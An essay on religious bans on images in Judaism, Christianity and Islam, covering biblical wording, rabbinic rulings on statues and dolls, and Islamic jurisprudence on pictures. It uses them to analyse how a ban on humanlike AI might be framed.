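# Religious Bans on Images and What They Show About Banning Humanlike AI

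## What image bans forbid, and what a ban on humanlike AI could mean

An image ban is a religious rule against making, owning, displaying or venerating certain kinds of images. Jewish, Christian and Islamic authorities have all issued such rules at different times, some banning only images of God and others almost any picture of a person or animal. The usual worry is idolatry, giving a made thing the worship owed to God. Some authorities and crowds have gone further and deliberately removed or destroyed images, which historians call iconoclasm. Since the 1960s some writers, and more recently some legislators, have wanted to ban another kind of likeness, machines that imitate human minds or persons.

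Judaism, Christianity and Islam have each held varying positions on images. Meyer and Stordalen (2019), in *Figurations and Sensations of the Unseen in Judaism, Christianity and Islam*, warn against assuming that believers followed the prohibitions of religious elites. Believers in all three religions made religious pictures, often with the approval of religious scholars.

### The wording of the commandment

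Most Jewish and Christian image bans go back to a few lines of the Ten Commandments, which the Bible gives twice, in Exodus 20 and Deuteronomy 5. In Exodus 20:3 God tells the Israelites to have no other gods. Verse 4 continues, "You shall not make for yourself a cult image", or any likeness of anything in heaven, on earth or in the water under the earth. In verse 5 comes "You shall not bow down to them or serve them". (The translation is the one that the historian of religion Christoph Uehlinger uses in Meyer and Stordalen's volume.)

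It is unclear whether "you shall not make" is a separate prohibition or is limited by "you shall not bow down." If it is separate, a parent who whittles a wooden fish for a child has broken the commandment. If it is limited, the fish is allowed, because the commandment forbids only making objects in order to worship them.

In the command not to bow to "them", the pronoun is plural, while the Hebrew for the image, *pesel*, is singular, so "them" fits the "other gods" of verse 3 better than the image of verse 4. Jonker (2011), in *Guarding the Mystery and Majesty of God*, reports wide agreement among biblical scholars that this mismatch arose because an editor inserted the line about images between the ban on other gods and the ban on bowing to them, which had originally been consecutive. The grammar does not quite require this explanation. A discussion of the Decalogue from Logos, a publisher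 of Bible software, says "them" could also refer to the image or the likeness, a view it attributes to the Reformed, Anglican and Orthodox traditions.

If an editor did insert the line, the ban on making images began as a separate rule, but that does not mean it covered every carving. Jonker reports the German scholar Matthias Köckert's view that *pesel* always means an image used in worship, whether in a sanctuary or at home, and never simply a work of art. The translators' note to Biblia's *Exodus 20:4* also says the law was not concerned with "any ordinary statue".

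The Exodus version of the commandment has a conjunction before the phrase "any likeness", but the Deuteronomy version does not. Another German scholar, Frank-Lothar Hossfeld, thought the conjunction made image and likeness two separate things, but Köckert thinks it only explains what an image is. Uehlinger suspects that the whole phrase was a further extension of the ban, meant to cover the small figures of animals and worshippers that people left in sanctuaries as gifts, which nobody would have worshipped. If he is right, the ban had already widened once before the text was finished. Scholars also dispute whose image the editor had in mind. Köckert argues for images of Israel's own God, Yahweh, since verse 3 had already ruled out other gods. Uehlinger thinks the editor wanted no cult images of Yahweh or anyone else.

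The vocabulary seems to favor the narrow reading, which also fits better with the rest of the Hebrew Bible. As Ehrlich's *Make yourself no graven image* points out, Moses makes a bronze serpent at God's command, and nobody criticizes Solomon for the oxen and lions in his temple. But the authorities who later applied the commandment worked from the finished text, which includes the words "any likeness". Some of them limited the ban by what an image depicts instead of what it is for. *Make No Graven Image* (1998), from the American Reformed ministry Ligonier, still does this, ruling out every image of God, "whether we intend to worship it or not".

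Religious traditions disagree even on whether the ban on images is a separate commandment. Judge (2015), in *The Relationship between the Worship of Other Gods And the Worship of Idols*, notes that Jews, Catholics and Lutherans treat the verses on other gods and on images as one commandment, while the Reformed and the Eastern Orthodox count two. Counting two does not always go with being stricter about images. The Reformed churches mostly were stricter, but the Orthodox venerate icons.

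### Three reasons for banning images

People who defend image bans have relied on three main reasons, and the reasons do not all condemn the same images.

One concern behind image bans is that people will worship the image. The Book of Wisdom, an ancient Jewish work that Catholics include in the Bible, tells how this starts without anyone setting out to found a cult. In the US Catholic bishops' (USCCB) text, *Wisdom, Chapter 14*, a father grieving for a child who died too soon makes an image of the child. He comes to honour the dead child as a god and hands down rites to his household. In time the custom becomes law.

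Another reason is that the maker usurps God's power to create. On this view, a sculptor who shapes a lion is competing with the God who made lions, even if nobody ever worships the sculpture. The plainest statement of this view comes from Islam. In *Sahih al-Bukhari 7559*, a hadith, or report of the Prophet Muhammad's words, God challenges those who try to create as he does to make an ant or a grain of wheat.

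Another objection is that images mislead people about what is in front of them. Christianity Today's article on the commandment mentions a biblical example, in which King Saul's men come for David, and David's wife Michal puts a statue in the bed so that they will think he is asleep there. Philo of Alexandria, a first-century Jewish philosopher, applied the objection to art in general. In the translation on Perseus, a digital library of ancient texts, he says Moses banished painting and sculpture because they imitate the truth falsely and beguile impressionable souls through the eyes. This objection may not be wholly Jewish in origin. Ehrlich relates the art historian Joseph Gutmann's argument that Philo took his distrust of art from Plato.

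Deuteronomy 4 makes a similar argument about God. The chapter forbids images because the Israelites heard a voice at the mountain but saw no form. A statue of God would therefore show a shape that no one had seen.

Someone who thinks that shaping animals trespasses on God's work has a reason to object to a wooden fish, but someone who fears only worship or deception does not, because nobody will pray to it or mistake it for a real fish.

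### Four kinds of rule

Whatever its reason, a ban needs a rule that identifies the forbidden thing by some feature, and four kinds of rule recur. A rule by form forbids a thing for how it looks or sounds. A rule by purpose forbids it for what its maker intends it to do. A rule by use forbids what people do with it, such as kneeling to it. A rule by effect forbids it for what it leads people to believe or feel.

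People can display an image without worshipping it. Ehrlich describes a third-century synagogue at Nehardea, in Babylonia, that housed a statue of the Parthian king. The statue symbolized the state, much as a national flag in a synagogue might today, and the Parthians did not worship their kings.

Under a rule by form against human figures, the statue must be removed. The rule depends only on whether the statue is a figure of a man and whether the resemblance is close enough. The second question is the problem of likeness, meaning the degree or kind of resemblance at which a rule begins to apply. A rule might cover any human outline or only a complete three-dimensional figure, and a mason with a chisel could change whether it applies to a statue.

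Under a rule based on purpose, the Parthian king's statue is allowed because whoever commissioned it wanted an emblem, not a god. An identical statue made for worship would be forbidden. Ehrlich contrasts this case with the Roman emperor Caligula's threat to put a statue of himself in the Jerusalem Temple. That statue was meant for worship, and it alarmed the Jewish leadership as the Parthian king's did not. Under such a rule, a maker can also be guilty without worshipping the idol. The medieval jurist Maimonides, in Sefaria's *Sefer HaMitzvot, Negative Commandments 2*, held a person who makes an idol for worship liable to lashes even if he does not worship it himself.

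If a rule bans only certain uses of images, such as bowing to them, the synagogue can keep the king's statue even after a visitor bows to it, because only the visitor has broken the rule.

A rule based on effect can't be applied until someone finds out how the statue affects the people who see it. The statue is lawful if the congregation walks past it as they would a flag, but it becomes unlawful if, after some years, people begin to feel that the king is present in the stone and can hear them. This is so even though neither the statue nor its maker's intention has changed. Something like this happened to the father's image in the Book of Wisdom.

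Real bans often mix these kinds. Sefaria's *Sefer HaChinukh 27*, from a medieval Jewish handbook of the commandments, forbids making statues that people will worship, which is close to a rule by purpose. The reason it gives is to remove a stumbling block, which is a concern about effects. The reason for a ban can therefore differ from the test for breaking it.

### Three things a ban on humanlike AI might target

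"Humanlike AI" is as ambiguous as "any likeness". People use the phrase for a system that presents itself as a person, and for one that its builders intend to match the inner life or the abilities of a human mind. A ban could target any of these, and a system could easily fit one description without fitting the others.

Presentation as a person concerns how a system appears to the people who deal with it. A telephone agent might have a woman's name, pause for breath, mention its weekend and never tell the caller that it is software. Companion chatbots, which offer an ongoing personal or emotional relationship, raise the same issue over months instead of minutes. Several current statutes address this kind of presentation. The system itself may be quite limited, since a short script with a human name and a photograph can pass for a person if the conversation is brief enough.

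Machine consciousness is different from resemblance to humans. A system is conscious, in the sense used here, if it has subjective experiences, perhaps including pain. Such a system might have no face or name and hold no conversations, while a chatbot could describe its sadness fluently and feel nothing. Researchers have no agreed test to tell the two cases apart, so a ban on conscious machines would need a substitute criterion, such as a list of designs that a leading theory of consciousness associates with experience.

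Humanlike general ability is the ability to do the intellectual work that people do in most fields. A system could have much of this ability without a personal manner, for example if it took in engineering problems and returned only columns of figures. A ban on such ability would have to specify which people set the standard, such as average adults or the best specialists in each field, and how many kinds of work a system must be able to do before the ban applies.

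A legislator who cares only about presentation could use any of the four kinds of rule. A rule by form could forbid synthetic voices that sound human. A rule by purpose could forbid building a system to pass it off as a person. A rule by use could forbid companies to use a humanlike system on customers without telling them. A rule by effect could forbid any system that leaves most of its users believing they have spoken to a human being. The telephone agent would break all four. A system with a human voice that opened every call by saying it was a machine would break the rule by form but probably none of the others.

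### Four tests of workability

Four tests help assess whether a ban works, which is a separate question from whether it is wise. They apply to bans on both statues and software.

A sculptor needs to know before he starts carving whether a rule forbids the statue he has in mind. He can usually tell if the rule bans human figures, but if it bans whatever leads people into error, he has to guess how strangers will react to the statue, including some who are not yet born.

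The effect of a ban depends partly on whether anyone can detect violations. A statue in a public square is harder to hide than a figurine in a bedroom, so the same rule may restrict temples but have little effect on households. Similarly, any customer can hear an AI's voice on the telephone, but outsiders cannot easily see what a company is training on its own computers.

It is hard to establish whether a ban makes the forbidden thing rarer, because written prohibitions survive far better than records of obedience. A strongly worded ban may even be evidence that people were doing what it forbade. Uehlinger reads the biblical texts partly in this way, as signs that Israelites had once worshipped Yahweh with images. He also notes that in the fourth century BCE, when the official temple cult no longer used a statue, coins from Samaria and Judah could still show Yahweh in human form. A fair test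 needs some idea of how common the images were before the ban, and of whether they disappeared or only moved to places the ban did not cover.

A ban may not last, because a new ruler can repeal it or officials can stop enforcing it without repealing it. Its scope can also change while its original wording stays the same. The King James Version uses "graven image" in the commandment, which an English reader could take as a ban on carving. According to Christianity Today, almost all newer translations render the same Hebrew word as "idol".

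## Jewish law on images, from the Bible to rulings on dolls

The Bible bans images but also contains orders to make some. In Exodus 25 God tells the Israelites to make two winged figures of beaten gold, called cherubim, for the lid of the ark, the chest that holds the tablets of the law. In Numbers 21 God has Moses make a serpent, which he makes of bronze, and any Israelite with a snakebite who looks at it lives.

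According to 2 Kings 18:4, King Hezekiah later broke the serpent in pieces because the Israelites had been burning incense to it. It looked the same as when Moses made it, so Hezekiah was judging it by its use. The rabbis who later worked out Jewish law on images had both this precedent and the words "any likeness" to work from, and they never relied entirely on either.

### Living among other people's statues

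The earliest collection of rabbinic law is the Mishnah, which rabbis in Palestine compiled early in the third century. One tractate, Avodah Zarah ("foreign worship"), deals with idolatry. Deuteronomy requires the Israelites to destroy the idols of the land. Neis points out in *Religious Lives of Image-Things, Avodah Zarah, and Rabbis in Late Antique Palestine* that the rabbis belonged to a minority under Roman military rule and could not do this. They instead ruled on which images a Jew could benefit from.

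Mishnah Avodah Zarah 3:1 contains three opinions on which images are forbidden. Rabbi Meir forbids all images because people worship them once a year. The other sages forbid only images holding a staff, a bird or an orb. Rabban Shimon ben Gamliel forbids any image holding an object.

Rabbi Meir's claim sounds like an exaggeration, and later rabbis tried to explain it. In the Talmud, the body of debate that grew up around the Mishnah, Rabbi Yohanan says that people in Rabbi Meir's own town did worship each image once a year, and that Rabbi Meir extended the ban to other towns as a precaution. In the same passage, which appears in Sefaria's *Idols or Art*, Rabbah limits the dispute to statues in cities. Everyone forbade statues in villages because, according to a note to the translation, villagers would not spend money on a statue just for ornament. The rabbis inferred the sculptor's purpose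 from where a statue stood and what it held.

Mishnah 3:3 applies similar thinking to household goods. Anyone who finds a vessel with a figure of the sun, the moon or a dragon on it must throw it into the Dead Sea. Rabban Shimon ben Gamliel limits the rule to valuable vessels, since nobody would put a god on a worthless one. Later rabbis counted bracelets and rings as respectable places for a figure, and kettles and towels as degrading ones.

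The best-known case is in Mishnah 3:4. A non-Jew finds Rabban Gamliel, a leading rabbi, in the bath of Aphrodite at Acco and asks how he can bathe there when the Torah forbids contact with idols. Gamliel waits until he is outside and replies, "I did not come into her domain, she came into my domain." He argues that only what people treat as a god is forbidden, and that they do not treat this statue as one. They put it up to decorate the bath, which was not built to honour Aphrodite. It also stands by a sewer, and everyone urinates in front of it, which nobody would do before a real god.

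Under this rule, an image's status depends partly on its purpose and partly on its use, and Gamliel had to be right about the bathers on both points. Neis doubts that Romans separated ornaments from gods as he did. They put images of the goddess Fortuna in toilets to protect the people using the toilets, so urinating near a goddess did not prove that she was only an ornament.

An image could also lose its forbidden status without any change to its appearance. In Hadran's *Avodah Zarah 43*, a translation of the Talmud with explanations, Rabbi Elazar HaKappar finds a ring with a dragon on it. He lets a non-Jewish boy pass, then tells a non-Jewish man to revoke the ring's status as an idol. When the man does not, the rabbi slaps him, and the man gives in. The rabbis conclude that a non-Jew can revoke an idol's status even against his will, provided he is old enough to understand idolatry.

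### Rabban Gamliel's moon charts

These rulings concern images that other people made. The rabbis of the Talmud discuss what a Jew may make in connection with a set of drawings. A new month began when witnesses reported seeing the new moon, and some of them described it badly. Rabban Gamliel kept pictures of the moon's shapes on a tablet on his wall and asked witnesses which one looked like what they had seen. But Exodus 20:20 forbids making gods of silver or gold "with Me", and the rabbis took those words to cover God's attendants in heaven, including the moon, so they asked how Gamliel could have such pictures.

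The Babylonian rabbi Abaye answered that the Torah forbids only likenesses of attendants that a person can truly reproduce. Nobody can make a moon, but a person can copy the furnishings of the Temple, so a seven-branched candelabrum is forbidden, while one with five, six or eight branches is allowed. The objection to this answer was an older teaching that forbids likenesses of attendants "on high", which nobody can reproduce either.

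Abaye then limited the ban to figures with all four faces of the creatures in Ezekiel's vision: ox, man, lion and eagle. That would allow a human face alone, but another old teaching permitted every face except the human one. A rabbi explained the exception with a reading he had heard in a lecture, which is the basis for the separate Jewish rule on human figures. With different vowels, the Hebrew *iti*, "with Me", can be read as *oti*, "Me", so that the verse means "you shall not make Me". Since God made human beings in his image, a figure of a person is too close to a figure of God.

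The rabbis still had to explain why a chart of the moon was allowed. Abaye suggested that the ban covered only angels in the highest heaven, but his opponents cited a teaching that extended it to the sun, moon, stars and constellations. The rabbis then turned from the moon itself to the circumstances of the chart.

The verse forbids making images, so perhaps Gamliel was allowed to have one that non-Jews had made for him. But non-Jews had also made Rav Yehuda's signet ring, and his teacher Shmuel had still told him to destroy the eyes of the figure on it. The reply was that the figure on the ring was raised, and people might suspect Rav Yehuda of idolatry. A Jew may not wear a ring with a raised figure but may seal with it, because it leaves a hollow in the wax. He may wear a ring with a sunken figure but may not seal with it, because it would leave a raised figure in the wax.

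One objection to the concern about suspicion was that Shmuel's father and Levi, another rabbi, had prayed in the Nehardea synagogue that housed the king's statue. The answer was that a public place is different because, as Hadran explains, nobody suspects a whole congregation of idolatry. Fuchsberg Center's *Avodah Zarah, Daf Mem Gimmel, Part 5* gives another reason, that the presence of others deters a person from worshipping the statue. It adds that the two rabbis attended this synagogue but do not seem to have run it, so the story may show what they tolerated more than what they approved of.

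Gamliel's chart hung in his own upper room, so the Talmud has three more answers for him:

- As head of the rabbinic court he always had people around him, which made the room effectively public.
- The chart was in pieces. Hadran takes this to mean that only whole figures are forbidden. The fourteenth-century commentator known as the Ran, in Sefaria's *Beit Yosef, Yoreh De'ah 141.10*, says instead that Gamliel put the pieces together only to examine witnesses, so visitors did not see a moon on other days.
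- He had it for study. Deuteronomy 18:9 forbids learning to do what the nations do, but a person may learn in order to understand and teach.

It matters whether these are three separate permissions or the last replaced the others. According to Dafyomi.co.il's *Human Images*, the Rosh, a leading authority of the early fourteenth century, accepted all three. The eleventh-century Rif cited only study, and Maimonides cited none of them. The Fuchsberg Center calls the study exception very broad and says that people often invoked it in later centuries to allow images.

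### What synagogues looked like

Despite these debates, at least one ancient synagogue had biblical scenes painted across its walls. Archaeologists uncovered it in the 1930s at Dura-Europos, a town on the border of the Roman and Persian empires. Posen Library's *Ancient Mosaics and Architectural Decorations* dates the building to the late second or third century and calls it the earliest synagogue known to have figural art. In one scene, Neis notes, the captured ark stands upright in a Philistine temple while the god Dagon lies in pieces, so the painters had to depict an idol to mock it.

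Some rabbis tolerated such painting, though this doesn't mean they approved of it. Posen Library's *Attitudes to Synagogue Art and Practices* includes a line from the Jerusalem Talmud recording that in the days of Rabbi Yohanan, one of the leading rabbis of third-century Palestine, people "started painting on walls, and he did not protest against it".

The mosaics are harder to reconcile with the law. The Jerusalem Post recounts that a shell exposed the first of these figural floors in 1918, at Na'aran near Jericho. Another was found at Beth Alpha in 1928. The centre of the Beth Alpha floor shows the Sun, much like the Greek god Helios, riding in his chariot inside a wheel of the zodiac. According to Art of the Middle Ages' *Beth Alpha synagogue*, members of the congregation paid for the floor. When Maimonides later explained which pictures of the sun the Mishnah forbids, his example was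 a crowned king sitting in a chariot. Perhaps the congregation thought that a figure they walked on could not be an idol, as Gamliel had thought of the statue by the sewer, but that is a guess.

Someone later removed such figures, and at Na'aran all the zodiac figures are gone. The Biblical Archaeology Society says that figures in synagogues became unacceptable from the sixth century. The change cannot have been quick or uniform, because an inscription at Beth Alpha probably dates the floor there to the reign of Justin I, who became emperor in 518.

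The damage seems best explained as the work of Jews, though that leaves open why they changed their minds about images. The iconoclasts mostly damaged human figures and spared nearly all the animals, the Hebrew inscriptions and the menorahs. On one zodiac floor the figures are missing but the Torah shrine and its two menorahs are intact, which the historian Steven Fine takes as a sign that the iconoclasts were Jews. Early twentieth-century scholars blamed outsiders, but with little evidence. According to an article on COJS, an online library of Jewish history, Samuel Klein suspected Christian zealots and Samuel Yeivin suspected the Muslim conquerors of the seventh century.

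At Meroth in Galilee, someone removed even less, cutting out only the eyes of a young soldier in a fifth-century mosaic and leaving his head, body and weapons alone. Shmuel had told Rav Yehuda to do much the same to the figure on his ring.

Finds like these cast doubt on the older view of Judaism as a religion without images. *The Dura Synagogue and Visual Midrash* describes how Dura led scholars to question whether third-century rabbis were as strict as assumed, and whether they spoke for most Jews. Raphael (2016) goes further in *The creation of beauty by its destruction*, saying that Jewish tradition is not aniconic (opposed to images as such). She suspects that the idea of an imageless Judaism appealed to Jews after emancipation because it helped them fit into Protestant society.

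Others see a change over time. Posen Library describes a "radical shift" towards human and animal figures in the late Roman period, which implies that Jews had been more reluctant to use them before. Yet even in that earlier period, the Temple authorities preferred to collect their annual tax in shekels from Tyre, which had good silver but also a portrait of the god Melkart. Some of those coins were defaced during the revolt against Rome that began in 66 CE. The historian Josephus also describes Jewish attacks on images, though some scholars think these were aimed at Roman power as much as at idolatry. Jews were probably stricter about images in some periods than in others, but it is hard to find a period in which they used none.

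### How the codes drew the line

In the twelfth century, Maimonides turned the Talmud's debate into a short rule. In Sefaria's *Mishneh Torah, Foreign Worship and Customs of the Nations 3*, he forbids making a human figure even for decoration, "lest others err and view them as deities". The ban covers only raised figures, such as statues and reliefs, and whoever makes one is liable to lashes. He allows sunken, painted and woven figures of people, as well as animals and plants in any form. He forbids images of the sun, moon, stars and angels even when they are flat.

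His reason is about effects, but the rule itself is a rule by form.

Maimonides banned flat images of the sun and moon but allowed flat images of people, though the bans on both kinds of image come from the same verse. Abraham ben David wrote in *Critical Notes on the Mishneh Torah* that he did not know where Maimonides had found this distinction, and held that a Jew may not make even a flat human figure. The Ran was also puzzled but offered a defence, which Sefaria's *Beit Yosef, Yoreh De'ah 141.19* preserves. He argued that we always see people in three dimensions, while the sun and moon look flat against the sky, so a flat image is a fair likeness of the moon but not of a man.

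In Sefaria's *Beit Yosef, Yoreh De'ah 141.22*, the Rosh rules that only a complete human figure is forbidden. He allows a head without a body because it is not a full likeness and arouses no suspicion.

The same text describes a different approach to likeness, taken by Joseph Colon, a fifteenth-century Italian rabbi who wrote about copies of the Temple. For Colon, likeness depended on the feature people use to identify a thing. A building counts as a copy only if its measurements match, because many houses are long and tall, but a candelabrum with seven branches counts at any height, because people recognise it by the branches.

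In the sixteenth century Joseph Karo put these rules into the Shulchan Arukh, which became the standard code of Jewish law, and Moses Isserles added notes on Ashkenazi customs. The passages are in Sefaria's *Does the Second Commandment Prohibit Representational Art?*. In Yoreh Deah 141:4 Karo forbids making a raised human figure, even for ornament, and forbids keeping one made by a non-Jew. He allows woven and painted figures, and allows even raised ones for study. Isserles is more lenient about found figures, unless there is evidence that they were made for worship. Karo covers rings in 141:5 and permits images of animals and plants in 141:6.

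In 141:7 Karo introduces the Rosh's view on incomplete figures with "some say", and readers disagree about whether he accepted it. According to the notes to Sefaria's *Mishneh Torah*, he did not, while *Sculpting a Face*, a ruling on the website Sheilot, treats it as his opinion. Isserles wrote that the custom followed the Rosh's view. However, the Semag, a thirteenth-century French code, had leaned towards forbidding even a face alone, and the seventeenth-century commentator known as the Shach said that anyone who followed the Semag would be blessed. For this reason, *Sculpting a Face* follows the strict view and tells the questioner not to sculpt a detailed face.

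Karo also wondered whether the law should follow changes in what people worship. According to a summary on Dafyomi.co.il, he reasoned that the non-Jews he knew of were now Christians, who no longer worshipped the sun or dragons but did worship a human face, so perhaps even flat images of human faces, including portraits, should now be forbidden. He held back because an earlier commentary implied that the law had not changed since the Talmud.

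Medieval German Jews disagreed even about images of animals. Rabbi Eliakim had images of lions and snakes removed from the synagogue at Cologne, citing an old commentary that forbade figures of beasts, birds and fish. Rabbi Ephraim allowed painted birds and horses because nobody worshipped them. Karo sided with Ephraim and wrote of Eliakim's removal, "I do not know what was achieved by this ruling."

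This makes the Birds' Head Haggadah, a Passover book made in Germany around 1300, puzzling. Many of its people have what look like birds' heads, and others have blank faces or helmets. The usual explanation is that the artist was avoiding the human face, but Maimonides and others allowed flat pictures of people, and anyone as strict as Eliakim would have objected to the birds. In 2013 the art historian Marc Epstein pointed out that the heads have small mammalian ears and argued that they are the heads of griffins, which are part lion and part eagle, and were used as a sign of nobility. Raphael accepts the griffins but thinks the artist was still using a legal device for altering the human form. The artist left no explanation, so either could be right.

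### A doll under each rule

Suppose a Jewish parent wants to buy a hard plastic doll with a moulded face and all its limbs from a factory run by non-Jews. Rabbi Meir's rule, applied literally to toys, would forbid it. The other sages would consider what the doll is holding, so a toy king with an orb would be worse than a toy nurse. By Rabban Gamliel's reasoning in the bathhouse, the doll is clearly not a god, since its owner drags it around by the hair.

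Some of the arguments over the moon chart favor allowing the doll, and others don't. Non-Jews made the doll, so the buyer has not broken the ban on making images. But it is three-dimensional, like the figure on Rav Yehuda's ring, and that could arouse suspicion. The same doll in a school playroom might be allowed, as the Nehardea statue was, and a doll for teaching anatomy would fall under the allowance for study.

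Under Maimonides's ruling, a Jew would be liable to lashes for moulding the doll, but not for printing the same figure as a paper doll. The Rosh would let a Jew make the doll if it lacked an arm. Karo's main rule forbids making or keeping the doll, but the opinion he reports in 141:7 allows an incomplete one.

Rabbis have ruled on dolls since at least the seventeenth century, as Gil Student explains in *Forbidden Images*, a Jewish Link article about Barbie. Joseph di Trani allowed dolls because they did not last, so nobody would take them for idols. Student doubts that this reasoning covers Barbie dolls, which can last for decades. Eliezer Deutsch, in twentieth-century Hungary, relied on the Mishnah's distinction between respectable and degraded vessels, and counted anything a child pulls across the floor as degraded. Ovadia Yosef, later Israel's Sephardi chief rabbi, quoted Deutsch with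 approval.

Two nineteenth-century authorities, Abraham Danzig and Naftali Tzvi Yehuda Berlin, went further and allowed people to own even full statues from a shop, because hardly anyone now worships statues and so the old suspicion is gone. But rabbis do not usually drop a rabbinic ban just because its reason no longer applies. Shmuel Wosner, in Israel, ruled that a doll is forbidden unless its owner defaces it, and Moshe Sternbuch recommended defacing dolls for anyone who fears God.

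The defacing can be very slight. *Halachos of Images of Humans and Celestial Objects*, a guide to current practice, advises cutting off an ear or nose and cites the nineteenth-century rabbi known as the Hatam Sofer, who held that removing the tip of either was enough. Raskin, in *Play Dolls in Halacha*, notes that others require the removal of a whole limb. If the tip is enough, a parent can comply in a few seconds, and the ban will do very little to reduce the number of dolls.

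Repairing a doll is more serious than owning one, because putting an arm back on may count as making a human figure, which the Torah itself forbids. *Is it permissible to keep a doll at home?* therefore recommends damaging an ear or the nose beforehand, so that a parent can later reattach a leg without completing the figure. The *Halachos* guide exempts Mr. Potato Head, whose parts are meant to come off, and allows snowmen because they have no ears or legs.

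Some toys don't resemble a person closely enough to fall under the ban. Aish's *Dolls, Figurines* lists Lego men and Raggedy Ann dolls as examples. Raskin says the same of cloth dolls, but he treats a cloth doll with a hard head as a head alone, which people may keep but should avoid making. He reports that the custom is to be lenient about owning dolls, though he still prefers that a parent remove a piece of the nose too small for the child to notice.

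The heads that display wigs for Orthodox women raise the same question. In *Concern of Idolatry in the Head of a Wig*, a rabbi rules that nothing needs to be removed from the head, since a factory product arouses no suspicion of idolatry. Not all shopkeepers in strictly Orthodox districts rely on that argument. Raphael reports that some shops there still display wig heads with the end of the nose chipped off.

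## Islamic rulings on pictures of living beings, 7th to 16th century

The Quran condemns idols but has no general ban on pictures. Sahner (2017), in *The First Iconoclasm in Islam*, cites verses 5:90 and 22:30 as warnings against idols, but finds nothing in the Quran as forceful as the biblical commandment against images. A few verses seem favorable to images. In 34:13, spirits make statues for King Solomon, whom Muslims count as a prophet, and the verse contains no criticism of him. In 5:110, Jesus shapes a bird from clay and breathes into it, and it comes alive, though only because God permits it.

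The Islamic rule on pictures comes from the hadith. In *Between Cult and Culture*, Flood (2002) finds two main objections there: usurping God's power to create, and *shirk*, which originally meant associating other gods with God and came to mean idolatry in general.

### The main hadith

According to a hadith in al-Bukhari's ninth-century collection, the makers of pictures will be told on Judgement Day to bring what they made to life. They will fail, and God will punish them. The Arabic word for such a maker, *musawwir* ("shaper"), is also one of God's names in Quran 59:24.

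Ibn Abbas, a cousin of the Prophet, gave this warning to a man who made pictures for a living, and the man turned pale. Ibn Abbas told him that if he had to carry on, he should make pictures of trees and of things without a soul. The exception for trees was quite generous, because in the hadith about the ant and the grain of wheat, God challenges people to create a plant as well as an animal. The early scholar Mujahid objected to pictures of fruit trees, but the later jurist al-Nawawi reports that nobody else agreed with him.

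Several other hadith concern Aisha, one of Muhammad's wives. In one story, he comes home from a journey, finds that she has hung a curtain with pictures on it, and pulls it down. She makes cushions out of the cloth, and he sits on them. In another, she buys a cushion with pictures on it for him to sit on, but he stands at the door and will not come in, because angels do not enter a house that has pictures. Some scholars reconciled the two stories by supposing that Aisha had cut through the figures when she cut up the curtain.

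Aisha also had dolls, and she said that she and her friends played with them in Muhammad's presence. In Abu Dawud's collection, also from the ninth century, Muhammad notices a horse with two wings made of rags among them and asks what kind of horse has wings. She asks if he hasn't heard that Solomon's horses had wings, and he laughs.

In a hadith about what to do with existing figures, the angel Gabriel stays out of the Prophet's house because of the images in it and tells him to cut off their heads "so they may become like trees", in Sahner's translation. Like Ibn Abbas, Gabriel distinguishes people and animals from plants, and a figure without a head counts as a plant.

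Historians disagree about when these reports began to circulate. Sahner reports that Rudi Paret first dated them to the end of the seventh century, while Daan van Reenen, who worked from a larger collection, preferred a date between about 720 and 775. The history of a silver incense burner fits the later date. The caliph Umar, who ruled from 634 to 644, gave the mosque at Medina the burner, which had human figures on it. Flood notes that a governor of the city had the figures made harmless only in 785. If the Prophet's companions had all known a firm rule against such figures, it is hard to see why Umar chose that gift, or why the mosque used it for so long.

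### What the jurists asked about a picture

Muslim jurists drew a few questions from these stories. They did not all ask the same ones, and the four main schools of Sunni law reached different answers.

Almost all of the rulings depended on whether the picture showed something with a soul. Under these rulings, people and animals have souls, but trees, buildings and mountains do not. The rule is based on the form shown in the picture, and it is easy for a painter to follow.

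Jurists also asked whether the figure cast a shadow, which separated statues from drawings. Flood describes a general consensus in the hadith against images with shadows, but he points out that the advice on what to do with existing images does not distinguish flat ones from solid ones. Jurists who wanted to allow flat pictures had better support in a hadith that says angels avoid a house with pictures "except a design on a cloth". One of the men who passed on the first half of that saying had a curtain with pictures on his own door. When this puzzled a visitor, his companion reminded him of the exception.

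Gabriel's instruction made it matter whether a figure was complete. The Hanbali jurist Ibn Qudama (d. 1223) asked whether a real animal could survive without the missing part. Removing the head, chest or belly took a figure out of the ban, but removing only an eye, a hand or a leg did not. This test is much more demanding than the Jewish practice of chipping a doll's nose.

The last question was where people put the picture. A picture on a wall or a turban had a place of honour, whereas people walked on one on the floor. Aisha's cushions were the precedent for this distinction, which made part of the law depend on how a picture was used.

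Al-Nawawi, a thirteenth-century Syrian jurist of the Shafi'i school, gave the best-known strict ruling. He held that making a picture of any animal was a grave sin, whether it was on a carpet, a coin, a vessel or a wall, because the maker was imitating God's creation. He considered having such a picture a sin if it hung on a wall or formed part of a person's clothing, but not if people walked or sat on it.

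Al-Nawawi rejected as false the view that only figures that cast a shadow are forbidden. He argued that the images on the curtain that angered the Prophet cast no shadow. He took the exception for a "design on a cloth" to mean a design of trees or other things without a soul. His argument about the curtain is strong, but his reading of the exception is less convincing, since designs of trees would not have needed one.

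Jurists of the Maliki school, which was dominant in North Africa and Muslim Spain, were often more permissive. They commonly banned outright only complete figures that cast a shadow. They disapproved of flat figures without forbidding them, and disapproved less, or not at all, when people walked on them. But Malikis did not all agree. Ibn al-Arabi, a judge in Seville who died in 1148, listed four opinions about keeping flat pictures: that all of them are allowed, that none are, that they are allowed if the figure is headless or broken up, and that they are allowed if people treat them without respect. He thought the third was the soundest.

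Most jurists made an exception for dolls. Al-Nawawi reports the view that little girls may play with them, but adds that Malik, founder of the Maliki school, disliked a man buying them for his daughter. Some scholars thought the hadith against pictures had cancelled the permission.

### One carpet

Suppose a workshop in Damascus weaves a wool carpet showing a horseman chasing a lion between two cypress trees. Everyone except perhaps Mujahid would accept the cypresses, but the horseman, his horse and the lion pose a problem.

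According to al-Nawawi, a weaver sins by weaving a lion into a carpet, even if he knows that the carpet will lie on a floor. A family that buys the carpet may walk on it but may not hang it on a wall.

On the common Maliki view, a lion woven into a carpet has no shadow, so the weaver has at worst done something a careful person would avoid. A family may walk on the carpet, and hanging it up is disliked but not forbidden. Read literally, Ibn al-Arabi's preferred opinion forbids the carpet even on the floor because the lion is whole, which oddly makes him stricter than al-Nawawi in this case.

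By Ibn Qudama's test, a lion depicted in wool is still an image if moths eat a paw, but not if they eat its head.

The family might also want to pray in the room. In another hadith, Muhammad asks Aisha to remove a curtain because its pictures keep distracting him during prayer. This objection is to the picture's effect, and it would apply more to the carpet on the wall than to the one underfoot.

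None of these tests depends on whether the weaver meant anyone to worship the lion, a question that had mattered a great deal to the rabbis of the Mishnah. Al-Nawawi could ignore purpose because he held that the offence was imitating God's work, which a weaver does whatever he intends.

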